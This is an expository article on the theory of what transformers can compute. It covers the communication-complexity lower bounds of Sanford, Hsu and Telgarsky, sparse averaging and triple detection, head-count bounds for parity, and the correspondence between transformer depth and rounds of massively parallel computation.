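# What transformers can compute: the theory of Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky

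## The question in 2023 and the model of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, such as the word fragments of a text, and alternates two operations: attention, which mixes information between tokens, and computation on each token separately. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Clayton Sanford and Daniel Hsu, both at Columbia University in 2023, and Matus Telgarsky of New York University study what transformers can and cannot compute. That year, in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, they asked how large a transformer must be to solve a given task as its input grows.

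### Results before 2023

Earlier positive and negative results both left that question open. On the positive side, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, to any accuracy, provided each token carries a marker of its position. Their proof uses a very deep but narrow network, with two attention heads per layer and a single number per head, whatever the length of the input. The proof cuts the space of inputs into small cubes of side δ. A series of attention layers gives every token a number that identifies the whole sequence around it, and a much longer series of per-token layers then converts each number into the required output. For n tokens of d numbers each, there are (1/δ)^(dn) cubes, and the construction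 needs on the order of n times that many layers. Ten tokens of one number each, at a resolution of one tenth, would need roughly 10¹¹ layers.

Yun and colleagues point out that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, since a network has to memorise an arbitrary continuous function cube by cube. But the worst case is a function without any structure, while the tasks of interest have a lot of it. The same bound applies to a highly irregular function and to finding the largest number in a list. Universality also doesn't distinguish transformers from older networks. Hsu's (2025) slides for a talk, *Transformers, parallelism, and the role of depth*, compare an attention head with an ordinary feedforward network. The head becomes a universal approximator as its embedding dimension goes to infinity, and the feedforward network becomes one as the width of its hidden layer goes to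 infinity.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved negative results about two formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. PARITY contains the bit strings with an even number of ones, and 2DYCK contains the correctly nested strings of round and square brackets. Hahn first considered "hard" attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score, and proved that any transformer of fixed size fails on both languages once the strings are long enough. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that the heads in the first layer attend to them, then repeats this for each later layer until the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. The transformer therefore cannot compute parity, which depends on all of the remaining bits.

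Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention, which real models use. If a network's weights stay fixed, changing one of n tokens changes its final output by at most order 1/n, so its predicted probabilities on PARITY approach chance as n grows. The theorem limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because even a tiny difference in probability may favour the correct answer. Hahn noted that proving the stronger result for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

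Hahn also observed that for any fixed limit on length, some transformer is correct on every input up to that limit. The number of heads and layers, or the magnitude of the weights, has to grow with the limit, but the proof does not show how fast. A recurrent network, which reads its input in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size, recognises PARITY with one bit of memory, so by this measure transformers rank below the networks they have largely displaced in practice.

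Some constructions before 2023 did specify the transformer's size. Liu and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2022 that a transformer whose depth is logarithmic in the input length can simulate a finite-state automaton. In their second paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky found it unclear whether such results were close to optimal, or even specific to transformers.

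### Attention and the size of a transformer

An attention head computes three vectors from each token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The inner product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how well token j matches what token i is looking for. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output at token i is the weighted average of all the values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

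For example, three tokens might have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and values 10, 20 and 30. If the first token has the query (2, 1), its scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the output is 14.25. Multiplying the query by five changes the scores to 10, 5 and 0, which raises the first weight above 0.99 and brings the output to 10.07, close to the first token's value. With a query of (0, 0), all three weights are one third and the output is 20, the plain average. A head can thus look up a single token, average over all of them, or do anything in between, depending only on the query and the keys.

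A layer runs H heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. A transformer of depth L stacks L such layers, with a function between them that acts on each token separately, in practice a small feedforward network or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The input length is N. The embedding dimension m is the number of entries in a head's vectors, and the precision p is the number of bits that store each entry. The width is the product mH, which measures how many numbers a layer carries per token. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) instead use "width" for mHp, the total in bits.

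The question is then how L, H and m must grow with N. In another set of slides, *Representational strengths and limitations of transformers*, Hsu (2023) calls a task easy if these sizes can grow more slowly than any fixed power of N, as log N does, and hard if they must grow at least as fast as some power, such as √N or N.

### Unlimited computation on each token

The theory of Sanford and colleagues rests on a model that allows any computation on a single token and restricts only the exchange between tokens. An MLP in this model may be any function from p-bit vectors to p-bit vectors, however hard it is to compute. Their 2024 paper gives the same freedom to the maps that produce queries, keys and values, lets these maps differ from position to position, and sets the precision at about log N bits, roughly what it takes to write down a position in the input.

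Their reason is that real models can do a lot of computation on each token but pass relatively little information between tokens. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, reads 2,048 tokens with an embedding dimension of 128 per head, while its MLPs work with 12,288 dimensions. GPT-4 could read 32,000 tokens, and Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 as an example of a current limit.

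The theory fits a whole layer less closely than it fits one head. According to the table of model sizes in Hsu's slides, GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer and a total width of 12,288, six times its input length N. A requirement that a layer have width close to N would therefore not have limited GPT-3. The requirement starts to matter when inputs lengthen faster than layers widen, so the theory describes a trend and does not diagnose any particular model. For GPT-4, the same table has question marks in place of the number of heads and the embedding dimension.

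Because each token can apply any function to its own content, tasks differ in difficulty under this model only when m is well below N. Suppose m is as large as N. Token i can then write N times its own content into coordinate i of its value vector and zeros everywhere else. A head that weights all tokens equally averages these vectors, which gives a single token a complete copy of the input. The MLP can then compute any function of that copy, so one layer solves every task and, as Sanford and colleagues remark, more depth brings no advantage.

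If no transformer of a given size can solve a task even with unlimited computation at each token, then no real transformer of that size can either, so the impossibility results apply fully to real transformers. A construction may not apply to them, because its per-token function might be a lookup table too large for any MLP one could build.

Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, defines expressivity as "whether and how efficiently an architecture can represent a target function". Learnability concerns whether training on data finds weights that represent the function. Hsu (2024), in *Transformers, parallelism, and the role of depth*, an earlier version of the talk on parallelism, lists several things that may explain an architecture's success, including its representational power, the computing resources needed to run it, and its learnability by stochastic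 gradient descent, the standard training method. Hsu adds that architectures are hard to compare fairly, since one might hold fixed the number of parameters, the running time or the amount of data. The theorems concern only representational power. An impossibility result applies to every training method, because training cannot find weights that do not exist, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them.

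### Set disjointness and the two-party simulation

Sanford and colleagues prove that a layer must be large by borrowing from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each sees only part of the input. Their main tool is the set disjointness problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold a subset of the same n items and want to know whether the subsets overlap. Andrew Yao showed in 1979 that any deterministic protocol for this problem needs at least n bits in the worst case.

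The proof uses the cases in which Bob holds exactly the items that Alice lacks. There are 2ⁿ of them, one for each subset Alice can hold, and the right answer is always "disjoint". Suppose that two of these cases, with Alice holding S in one and T in the other, produced the same sequence of messages. If Alice swapped S for T while Bob kept his set, the messages would stay the same. The same holds for the opposite swap. But since S and T differ, at least one of the two swaps produces overlapping sets, and the protocol would wrongly answer "disjoint". Each case therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and 2ⁿ different sequences require n bits.

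The link to transformers is that two people can run an attention layer together without showing each other their tokens. Alice holds one half of the sequence and Bob the other. Both know the network's weights and the one token whose output they want. In the example above, suppose Alice holds the first two tokens, Bob holds the third, and they want the output at the first token, whose query (2, 1) both know. They do the following for each head.

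1. Alice adds up the exponentials of the scores of her own tokens and sends Bob the logarithm of the sum. Here the sum is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and its logarithm is 2.31.
2. Bob adds the exponentials for his tokens, which gives the full denominator of the softmax, 11.11, and sends its logarithm, 2.41, back to Alice.
3. Alice computes her share of the weighted average, (7.39 × 10 + 2.72 × 20) / 11.11 = 11.55, and sends it to Bob. In general this share is a vector of m numbers.
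4. Bob adds his own share, 30 / 11.11 = 2.70, and obtains the head's output, 14.25.

Bob adds up the outputs of all H heads, applies the MLP that follows the layer and reads off the answer. Most of the bits are sent in the third step, which requires m numbers for each of the H heads. Sanford and colleagues allow on the order of p log log N bits for each number so that rounding does not spoil the result. The total is therefore about mpH bits, up to a factor of log log N. This factor hardly matters because it is between four and five for a million tokens, with logarithms to base two.

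A task encodes set disjointness if Alice can fill in her half of the tokens from her set alone, and Bob his half from his set alone, so that the correct output at the shared token reveals whether the sets overlap. Triple detection, in which the output at a token must indicate whether it belongs to a triple of numbers that sum to zero modulo M, is such a task, with n = (N − 1)/2 items. If a single layer solved it, Alice and Bob could settle disjointness by simulating the layer. Since this requires at least n bits of communication, mpH must be at least of the order of N / log log N. With a precision of about log N bits, the width has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the input.

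The split into halves is only a convenience. For a lookup task, Hsu gives Alice and Bob alternating positions and uses a simpler problem called Index. Alice holds a string of T bits, Bob holds a position in it, and Bob must name the bit at that position after a single message from Alice. She has to send T bits because she does not know which bit Bob needs.

The restriction to a single layer is harder to remove. After one layer, every token may contain a mixture of Alice's and Bob's inputs, and neither can compute the next layer's keys and values alone. They would have to repeat the exchange for all N tokens, which takes more than the n bits that disjointness requires, so the argument no longer produces a contradiction.

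## One attention layer: sparse averages, pairs and triples

The two-party simulation shows that a single layer must be wide to do some tasks. In the same 2023 paper, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky construct small layers that can do other tasks.

### Sparse averaging

In the sparse averaging task, each token holds a data vector of dimension d′ and length at most one, together with a list of q positions in the sequence. The output at each token must be within ε of the average of the data at its listed positions. Suppose q = 2 and four tokens hold the data 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. If the first token lists positions 2 and 4, its output should be 0.7. If the third lists positions 1 and 2, its output should be 0.5. The lists are arbitrary, so a network cannot rely on related tokens being close together.

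One head solves the task if it spreads its weight evenly over the listed tokens and gives the others almost none. The values are the data, but the keys are harder to choose, because every possible list needs a query that picks out exactly its own q tokens. Sanford and colleagues give each position a fixed key made of random signs, scaled to length one. Such vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so the sum of the listed keys is a fair first guess at the query. Its inner product is close to 1 with each listed key and close to 0 with the rest, but the small errors can add up. A lemma from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a corrected query whose inner product is exactly 1 with every listed key and at most 1/2 with every other.

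The head then multiplies the query by a factor of about 2 ln(4N/ε), which is 26 for N = 1,000 tokens and an error of ε = 0.01. Before normalisation, each listed token has weight e²⁶ and every other token at most e¹³. With q = 3, the unlisted tokens together receive less than 0.1 per cent of the total weight.

The embedding dimension m must be large enough for the same keys to work for every list. For any one small group of keys, the probability that randomly chosen sign vectors are too far from orthogonal shrinks exponentially with the dimension, while the number of groups grows like N to a power proportional to q. A dimension of order q log N is enough to bring the sum of these probabilities below one, so suitable keys exist. The embedding also needs room for the data, so m is of order d′ + q log N.

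With unlimited precision, the factor log N disappears. Each position j gets a distinct number tⱼ and the key (tⱼ, tⱼ², …, tⱼ^(2q)). The polynomial 1 − ∏(t − tⱼ)², with the product over the listed positions, equals 1 at those positions and is smaller everywhere else. Its degree is 2q, so its value at any position is the inner product of that position's key with a query containing the polynomial's coefficients, with one extra entry for the constant term. But the polynomial may come extremely close to 1 at an unlisted position, and the head then needs many bits to distinguish that position from the listed ones.

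A reduction from set disjointness shows that a much smaller head cannot compute these averages. Alice's set determines one token's list, and Bob's set determines the data. Each of q items has two positions. Alice lists the first position if she holds the item and the second if she does not. Bob stores +1 at the first position if he holds the item, and −1 everywhere else. The average is −1 exactly when the sets are disjoint. Alice sends Bob the vectors of her one token, which take on the order of mp bits, and Bob computes the rest. Disjointness requires on the order of q bits of communication, so mp must be at least of order q, which matches the construction up to logarithmic factors. The embedding dimension of a head therefore limits how many arbitrary tokens it can select at once.

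### The same task in other networks

A recurrent network needs far more memory, even when q = 1 and the data are single numbers. If the first half of the sequence contains the data and the second half the requests, the network must remember every data item at the midpoint, because any of them may be requested later. Sanford and colleagues prove that this takes at least (N − 1)/2 bits of memory, whatever the network computes at each step. Even if the network can read the input a constant number of times, the memory it needs is still proportional to N.

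A fully connected network takes in the whole sequence as one long vector. If q is at most N/2, its first layer needs a width of at least Nd′/2. In a narrower layer, some change to the data alters the correct output but leaves every unit's input unchanged. The later layers cannot detect that change, however large they are.

These comparisons cover width or memory per step, not total work. A transformer keeps a vector for each of the N tokens and scores every pair of tokens, so its total memory also grows with N and its computation grows with N².

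The paper includes a small training experiment with N = 20, q = 3, data of dimension four and 1,000 training examples. It compares an attention layer with an embedding dimension of 100, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, and a two-layer LSTM (a common recurrent network) with a hidden state of 800 numbers. Only the attention layer performed well on new examples, over five runs and several variations of the set-up. After training, its weights concentrated on the listed tokens, as in the construction. The tokens contained vector codes for the listed positions instead of integers, which made the task easier than the theoretical version.

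The lower bounds do not explain this result. At this size they require a first layer of only 40 units and a memory of ten bits, and both of the other networks had much more. The LSTM may have done poorly because a standard LSTM reads in one direction, while a token can list positions that come later. The experiment is therefore evidence that attention learns this task from few examples, not evidence about whether the other networks could represent it.

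### Pairs and triples

In pair detection, or Match2, each token holds a whole number and must output 1 if its number and some token's number sum to zero modulo M. In triple detection, or Match3, it must output 1 if its number and two numbers from the sequence sum to zero modulo M. With M = 10 and the sequence 1, 3, 6, 8, no token belongs to a pair. The first three tokens form a triple, since 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. The 8 also belongs to a triple, because a triple can use a position more than once and 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.

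A single head with m = 3 solves pair detection. It places each number x on a circle at the angle θ = 2πx/M. The query of token i is c(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1), where c is a large constant, and the key of token j is (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0). Their inner product is c·cos(θᵢ + θⱼ), which reaches its maximum c exactly when the two numbers sum to zero modulo M. For M = 10 and a token holding 3, the number 7 scores c and the number 6 scores 0.81c. An extra blank token has the key (0, 0, 1), so it always scores c. The blank token has value 0 and every other token has value 1. Without a match, nearly all the weight goes to the blank token and the output is close to 0. With β matches, the output is close to β/(β + 1), which is at least one half, so an MLP can separate the two cases.

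Set disjointness can be encoded as triple detection, so one layer needs mpH of at least order N / log log N, as explained in the previous section. To encode the two sets, Sanford and colleagues set the first token to 0. For each item i, one of Alice's tokens holds i if the item is in her set, and one of Bob's holds M − i if it is in his. A token holds 1 as filler if its item is not in that person's set. The first token should then belong to a triple exactly when the sets overlap.

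This encoding has a flaw. A triple may repeat a position, so a token holding 0 always belongs to one: 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by excluding zeros from the input and setting the first token to 1, so the two numbers for a shared item must sum to −1 modulo M. With M = 12 and three items, Alice's tokens can hold 2, 4 and 6, and Bob's 9, 7 and 5, with 1 in place of any item they lack. If Alice has items 1 and 3 and Bob has items 2 and 3, the sequence is 1, 2, 1, 6, 1, 7, 5. The only triple that includes the first token is 1 + 6 + 5 = 12, which comes from the shared item 3. The reduction works with these numbers, so the bound still holds.

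Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer fails at infinite precision unless the number of heads, the embedding dimension or the size of the output MLP grows as a power of N. Counting exchanged bits doesn't work at infinite precision, so their proof fixes part of the input, treats the rest as parameters, and compares how many different yes-or-no patterns the task and the layer can produce. They have to limit the MLP because a single number of unlimited precision could encode the whole input, and an unrestricted MLP could decode it.

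### Ways around the triple bound

Two layers, each with one head of constant dimension, can solve the inputs that are hard for one layer. The first token's number is fixed in these inputs, so the first layer can use pair detection to mark every token that has a suitable partner. The second layer then checks, at the first token, whether any token is marked. These inputs therefore separate one layer from two, but they do not show that two layers fail on triples in general.

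Third-order attention, which Sanford and colleagues define, removes the difficulty by having each token score all pairs of other tokens. A single unit with m = 5 then solves triple detection, because the cosine of a sum of three angles expands into four products of sines and cosines, leaving the fifth entry for the blank token. This requires on the order of N³ scores, or a billion for a thousand tokens, compared with a million in ordinary attention.

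Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose Strassen attention, which takes less computation. It scores three tokens by adding three inner products, one for each pair. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so summing over all pairs becomes a matrix multiplication, which known algorithms can do in about N^2.37 steps. Strassen attention can still detect triples, because the squared distance between xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ and a target expands into terms that involve at most two of the numbers. Two heads are enough, one for the target M and one for 2M.

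They also trained one-layer models on sequences of 30 to 35 numbers with M = 37. Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy, while standard attention did clearly worse. The test was not very demanding, since most of the 50,000 sequences were reshuffled copies of at most 5,000 originals and the authors split them at random into training and test data. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports a similar gap on sequences of 16 numbers, where standard attention did worse than two cubic-time mechanisms even with greater depth and more data. With so few tokens, this gap too mostly concerns learning.

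Ordinary attention can also detect triples under some restrictions on where their members appear. If the other two members of the triple must be next to each other, two layers with m = 3 are enough. The first adds each pair of neighbours, and the second runs pair detection on the sums. If all three members lie within K positions of one another, a single layer with m of order K log N can use sparse averaging to collect each token's neighbourhood, which the MLP then checks for triples.

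Sanford and colleagues suspect that language nearly always offers such hints. A subject, verb and object usually stand close together, and a model can link two of them before it adds the third. Pair detection, by contrast, might be a basic step in working out which words refer to the same thing. The paper includes no test of these ideas on language data, and the researchers leave the search for practical tasks with irreducible triples to linguists and others.

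### The conjecture about deeper networks

Sanford and colleagues conjecture that a multilayer transformer can solve the general triple task only if its depth, width or precision grows as a power of N. Their informal argument takes M = N⁴ and draws all the numbers at random, so that a triple occurs by chance with probability at most 1/N. In half the inputs, they plant a triple at random positions by adjusting one number. Any two of the three planted numbers still look random and unrelated, so a transformer cannot tell which numbers form the triple until some token combines information about two of them.

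They estimate that each head gives a token information about at most mp further inputs, so after L layers of H heads a token has information about at most mpHL inputs. The chance that a given token has information about two of the three planted positions is then of order (mpHL/N)². The chance that any of the N tokens does is of order (mpHL)²/N, which stays small unless mpHL reaches about √N.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a token has full information about some inputs and none about the rest. A short vector can depend slightly on every input, as an average does, and the argument does not rule out that several layers of such mixtures could reveal a triple. A literature search in December 2026 found neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture.

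For a related graph problem, the 2023 paper proves a bound at every depth. The input is a directed graph on N nodes, and the transformer must determine at each token whether that token's node lies on a cycle of three edges. The attention scores may depend on which edges exist. To solve this problem, mpHL must be at least of order N / log² N. The simulation works for many layers because a graph contains about N² bits. Alice and Bob exchange on the order of mpHL·N log² N bits to solve a disjointness problem with N²/16 items. Triple detection has only N numbers as input, which is too few for this method.

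### Parity and the number of heads

The two-party argument gives no useful lower bound for the parity of n bits, because Alice can send Bob the parity of her half in one bit. One layer can compute parity in the 2023 model, because a head that weights all tokens equally outputs the fraction of ones, and an unrestricted MLP can compute the parity from that fraction. The question is more interesting when the read-out, the computation after attention, is limited. Two-layer constructions of fixed size have existed since 2022, but whether one layer could suffice remained open until 2026.

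Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that it cannot. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity this is n, since every flip changes the answer. Once the last bit is fixed, each number that a head outputs is a ratio of two linear functions of the other bits. The layer's decision therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem of Daniel Kane bounds the average sensitivity of such a function by about √n, up to powers of log n. This bound is nearly the best possible, because one head can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is about √n.

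The result covers a transformer whose size stays fixed as n grows. To find out how fast the size must grow, Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, considered a layer with h heads whose read-out is a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials, of degree p. Here p is a degree and has nothing to do with precision. The layer can compute parity only if hp ≥ n/4. The proof is short:

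1. The weight on token i depends on two bits, the token's own and that of the last token, which supplies the query. Any function of two bits is a polynomial of degree at most 2, so each head outputs ratios of such polynomials.
2. Putting the sum of h heads over a common denominator gives ratios of degree at most 2h.
3. The read-out raises the degree to at most 2hp.
4. A rational function whose sign gives the parity of n bits must have degree at least n/2, as Paturi and Saks showed in 1994. Hence 2hp ≥ n/2.

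The proof does not depend on the embedding dimension, so wider heads do not help. Hsu extends the bound to read-outs that are small ReLU networks, the usual kind of MLP, by approximating them with rational functions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 derived and wrote up this extension. If a network of constant depth ℓ and width w separates odd from even by a margin that is not too small, h·w^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n.

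Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, remove the gap between the lower and upper bounds. In their model, the query comes from a separate token that carries no input, so each weight depends on a single bit, and the read-out takes the sign of a polynomial. Computing parity then requires the number of heads times the polynomial's degree to be at least n, and they construct a layer for every combination that meets this condition. The same holds for any function that depends only on the number of ones, with n replaced by the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the function.

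With a linear read-out, computing the parity of n bits takes exactly n heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, give an elementary proof that fewer heads fail, at any dimension or precision. They multiply out the denominators of k heads, which leaves a sum of products that each involve at most k bits. If there are k + 1 bits, every product misses at least one. They then add up the expression over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd. Each product cancels, because flipping a bit it misses reverses the sign but leaves the product unchanged, so the total is zero. But if the layer computed parity, no two of the signed values would have opposite signs and some would be nonzero, so the total could not be zero.

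Two heads show how the matching construction works for two bits. If c is the number of ones, the heads can have denominators c + 1 and c + 2 and together produce

1 + 3.75/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2),

where the first head absorbs the constant 1. The result is 0.375 for c = 0, about −0.04 for c = 1 and about 0.06 for c = 2, so its sign gives the parity. Each further head allows one more change of sign. By this count, a layer with GPT-3's 96 heads and a linear read-out could compute the parity of at most 96 bits, though GPT-3 follows each attention layer with an MLP.

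Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, independently found the same count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived their main theorems in about nine and a half hours without human help after the initial prompt, and the proof checker Lean verified them. For any function of the number of ones, the number of heads needed equals the number of times the function's value changes as the ones increase from 0 to n, so majority needs one head and parity needs n. For functions of n bits in general, Rajaraman and colleagues show that 2ⁿ heads always suffice and that almost all functions need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n².

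## Depth as rounds of parallel computation

The two-party argument rarely extends beyond one layer. In their 2024 paper, Sanford and colleagues studied deeper networks by replacing the two parties with many machines. They proved that the number of layers in a transformer corresponds, up to a constant factor, to the number of rounds of communication in a cluster of computers with small memories.

### Massively parallel computation

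Massively parallel computation (MPC) is a model of systems such as MapReduce, which process data too large for any one computer. The machines split an input of N words of about log N bits each. Each machine's memory holds s = N^δ words, where δ < 1, so no machine can store the whole input. In each round, every machine can compute any function of its memory, however difficult, and send messages to any machines. It can send at most s words and receive at most s words, and the words it receives become its memory for the next round. A protocol's complexity is its number of rounds, regardless of how much local computation it uses.

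Suppose a graph has eight nodes with two neighbours each, and the machines must determine whether it is one cycle of eight nodes or two cycles of four. Machine i starts with the names of node i's two neighbours. In each round, every machine sends each of its two names to the machine with the other name. If the graph is the cycle 1, 2, …, 8, machine 3 holds 2 and 4, so it sends "4" to machine 2 and "2" to machine 4. In the same round, machine 3 receives "1" from machine 2, which holds 1 and 3, and "5" from machine 4, which holds 3 and 5. After one round, machine 3 holds 1 and 5, the nodes two steps away. After the second, it holds 7, the node four steps away. If the graph were the two cycles 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8, machine 3 would receive its own name in the second round. The distance covered doubles each round, so N nodes take about log₂ N rounds.

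Some tasks take only a constant number of rounds. To sort a list, for example, the machines send a random sample of the items to one machine, which uses the sample to divide the range of values into one interval per machine. Each machine then collects and sorts the items in its interval.

### From rounds to layers

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round MPC protocol, provided the protocol uses no more machines than there are tokens. Each token position acts as one machine. The first layer moves the input words to the right positions, and every later layer performs one round. The functions that produce queries, keys and values can be arbitrary in this model, so they do the local computation. An attention head must deliver the messages, although it can only compute averages.

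The head uses a variant of sparse averaging that swaps the roles of queries and keys. Each sender's key encodes the list of machines it writes to, and each receiver's query encodes its own position. Every receiver then obtains the average of its senders' value vectors. The swap is needed because a receiver has no advance information about which machines will write to it, so it cannot list the positions to read.

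But the messages can't always be recovered from their average. In the example, machine 3 should receive 1 and 5, whose average is 3, but 2 and 4 have the same average. A sender also has only one value vector for all its recipients, so machine 3 also receives the message that machine 2 meant for machine 1.

Sanford and colleagues therefore divide the vector into many slots and copy each message into several of them, along with its sender, its addressee and a flag equal to 1. The sender and addressee determine which slots a message uses, and a sender leaves a slot blank if two of its own messages would use it. With two senders, the averaged flag is 0 if neither used the slot, 1/2 if one did and 1 if both did. The receiver's MLP discards the blank slots and the collisions, doubles the contents of the others and keeps only the messages addressed to the receiver. In the paper's example with seven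 slots, four hold a single message, two hold collisions and one is blank.

This redundancy requires a larger embedding dimension m. A machine receives messages from up to s senders, and each sender has up to s messages, so one average may include up to s² messages. If each message uses a given slot with probability about 1/s², the chance that the slot holds a particular message and no other is also of order 1/s². The assignment of messages to slots must work for every possible combination of s² messages, and there are about N^(2s²) of these. Such an assignment exists with on the order of s⁴ log N slots, and this number determines m. The construction also needs about log log N heads per layer to handle messages of different lengths.

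Since one layer can solve every task once m reaches N, the theorem is nontrivial only if s is below N^(1/4). For a million tokens, this means each machine can have at most about 32 words of memory, even before counting the logarithm.

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) removed most of this loss in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*. If the machines have N^δ words of memory, an embedding dimension of N^(δ+ε) is enough, for any constant ε above zero. The proof rearranges the protocol so that each machine sends messages to only a few others per round, which multiplies the number of rounds by a constant. The fourth power then applies to the small number of recipients instead of the whole memory. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, summarize the simulation's overhead as a constant factor in depth and an arbitrarily small power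 of N in width.

### From layers back to rounds

MPC can also simulate transformers. For a transformer with L layers and width N^δ, Sanford and colleagues construct a protocol whose machines have slightly more memory, N^δ′ words, where δ′ > δ. The protocol takes on the order of L/(δ′ − δ) rounds.

Each token has a "token machine" that computes its query, key and value, and each pair of tokens has an "inner product machine" that computes the score. Sending a query to N inner product machines at once would exceed the limit on messages, so a tree of "propagation machines" passes it on. If each can forward the query to 100 others, three steps reach a million machines. The sums of exponentials and weighted values travel back up the tree, much as Alice and Bob combined their shares, and the token machine applies the MLP. With a tree of depth D, a layer takes 2D + 3 rounds, or nine in this example.

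The protocol assigns a machine to every pair of tokens, so it needs about N² machines, or 10¹² for a million tokens. It is meant for transferring impossibility results to transformers and would be impractical for running them. If a task requires many rounds even with N² machines, a transformer of small width needs many layers for it.

### Graph connectivity

The main application is finding the connected components of a graph given as a list of edges. Let D be the largest diameter of any component, where a component's diameter is the length of the longest shortest path between two of its nodes. An MPC algorithm by Coy and Czumaj takes on the order of log D rounds. Sanford and colleagues convert it into a transformer with depth of order log D and embedding dimension N^ε, for any constant ε above zero.

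Whether fewer layers could suffice depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. It states that distinguishing one cycle on N nodes from two cycles on N/2 nodes takes a number of rounds proportional to log N, if each machine has memory at most N^(1−ε) and the number of machines is polynomial in N. The doubling protocol above would then be optimal up to a constant factor. A transformer of small width that decided connectivity in depth much less than log N would yield an MPC protocol that refutes the conjecture. That protocol could use N² machines, since the conjecture allows any polynomial number. For graphs of diameter D at least N^ε, the same reasoning gives a minimum depth of order log D at any width up to D^(1−ε), which matches the construction.

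In the paper on graph algorithms, Sanford and colleagues extend both bounds to problems that MPC can convert to and from connectivity in a constant number of rounds. These include deciding whether a graph is bipartite and whether it can be drawn in the plane without crossings. For these problems the transformer may need many extra blank tokens or a width slightly above √N. With such a width, logarithmic depth also suffices for shortest paths, but it is unknown whether a narrow transformer with blank tokens could find them. Counting the nodes or checking for a particular edge takes one layer.

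Graph neural networks (GNNs), by contrast, send messages only along the edges of the input graph. Andreas Loukas proved in 2019 that for some graphs with N edges, a GNN of width m and depth L needs L√m to be at least about N^(1/4) to decide whether a given subset of the edges forms a connected graph. The proof allows unlimited computation at each node and doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. A transformer can solve the same task with logarithmic depth because, in each layer, any token can attend to any other, regardless of the graph's edges.

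The difference becomes large only for very large graphs. For a million edges, N^(1/4) is about 32 and log₂ N is about 20, and the theorems don't specify the constant factors. Sanford and colleagues trained both kinds of network to decide connectivity on GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about graphs. With 1,000 training examples, a transformer with 60 million parameters reached 92.9 per cent accuracy and the best of three GNNs reached 94.0. With 100,000 examples, the transformer reached 98.0 per cent, while the best GNN reached only 94.4. Having the edges built into its structure thus helped the GNN when data were scarce, but the transformer improved more with additional data.

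### Why the lower bound is still conditional

The direct way to prove a lower bound on the number of rounds uses polynomials. After r rounds in which each machine receives at most s bits, every output bit is a polynomial of degree at most s^r in the input bits, as *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) recounts. A function that requires degree n therefore takes at least log n / log s rounds. But no function of n bits has degree above n, so with s = n^(1/10) the method cannot prove a lower bound above ten rounds. *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020) extends the approach to the two-cycle problem and to machines that can read from a shared memory, but its bound is also constant when s is a power of n.

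Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang explained in 2018 why going further is hard. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. One can cut such a circuit into slices of depth δ log₂ n. A gate at the top of a slice depends on at most n^δ values from the slice below, few enough to fit on a single machine. The number of slices is constant, so MPC with enough machines evaluates the circuit in a constant number of rounds. *Efficient Circuit Simulation in MapReduce* (2019) gives such a simulation under the tighter limits of the MapReduce model.

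So if the two-cycle problem requires more than a constant number of rounds, it lies outside NC¹. But a program can solve it with only logarithmic memory, by following the edges from one node and counting the steps until it returns. A proof of the conjecture would therefore show that some problems solvable with logarithmic memory cannot be solved by logarithmic-depth circuits. Whether such problems exist is a long-standing open question in complexity theory.

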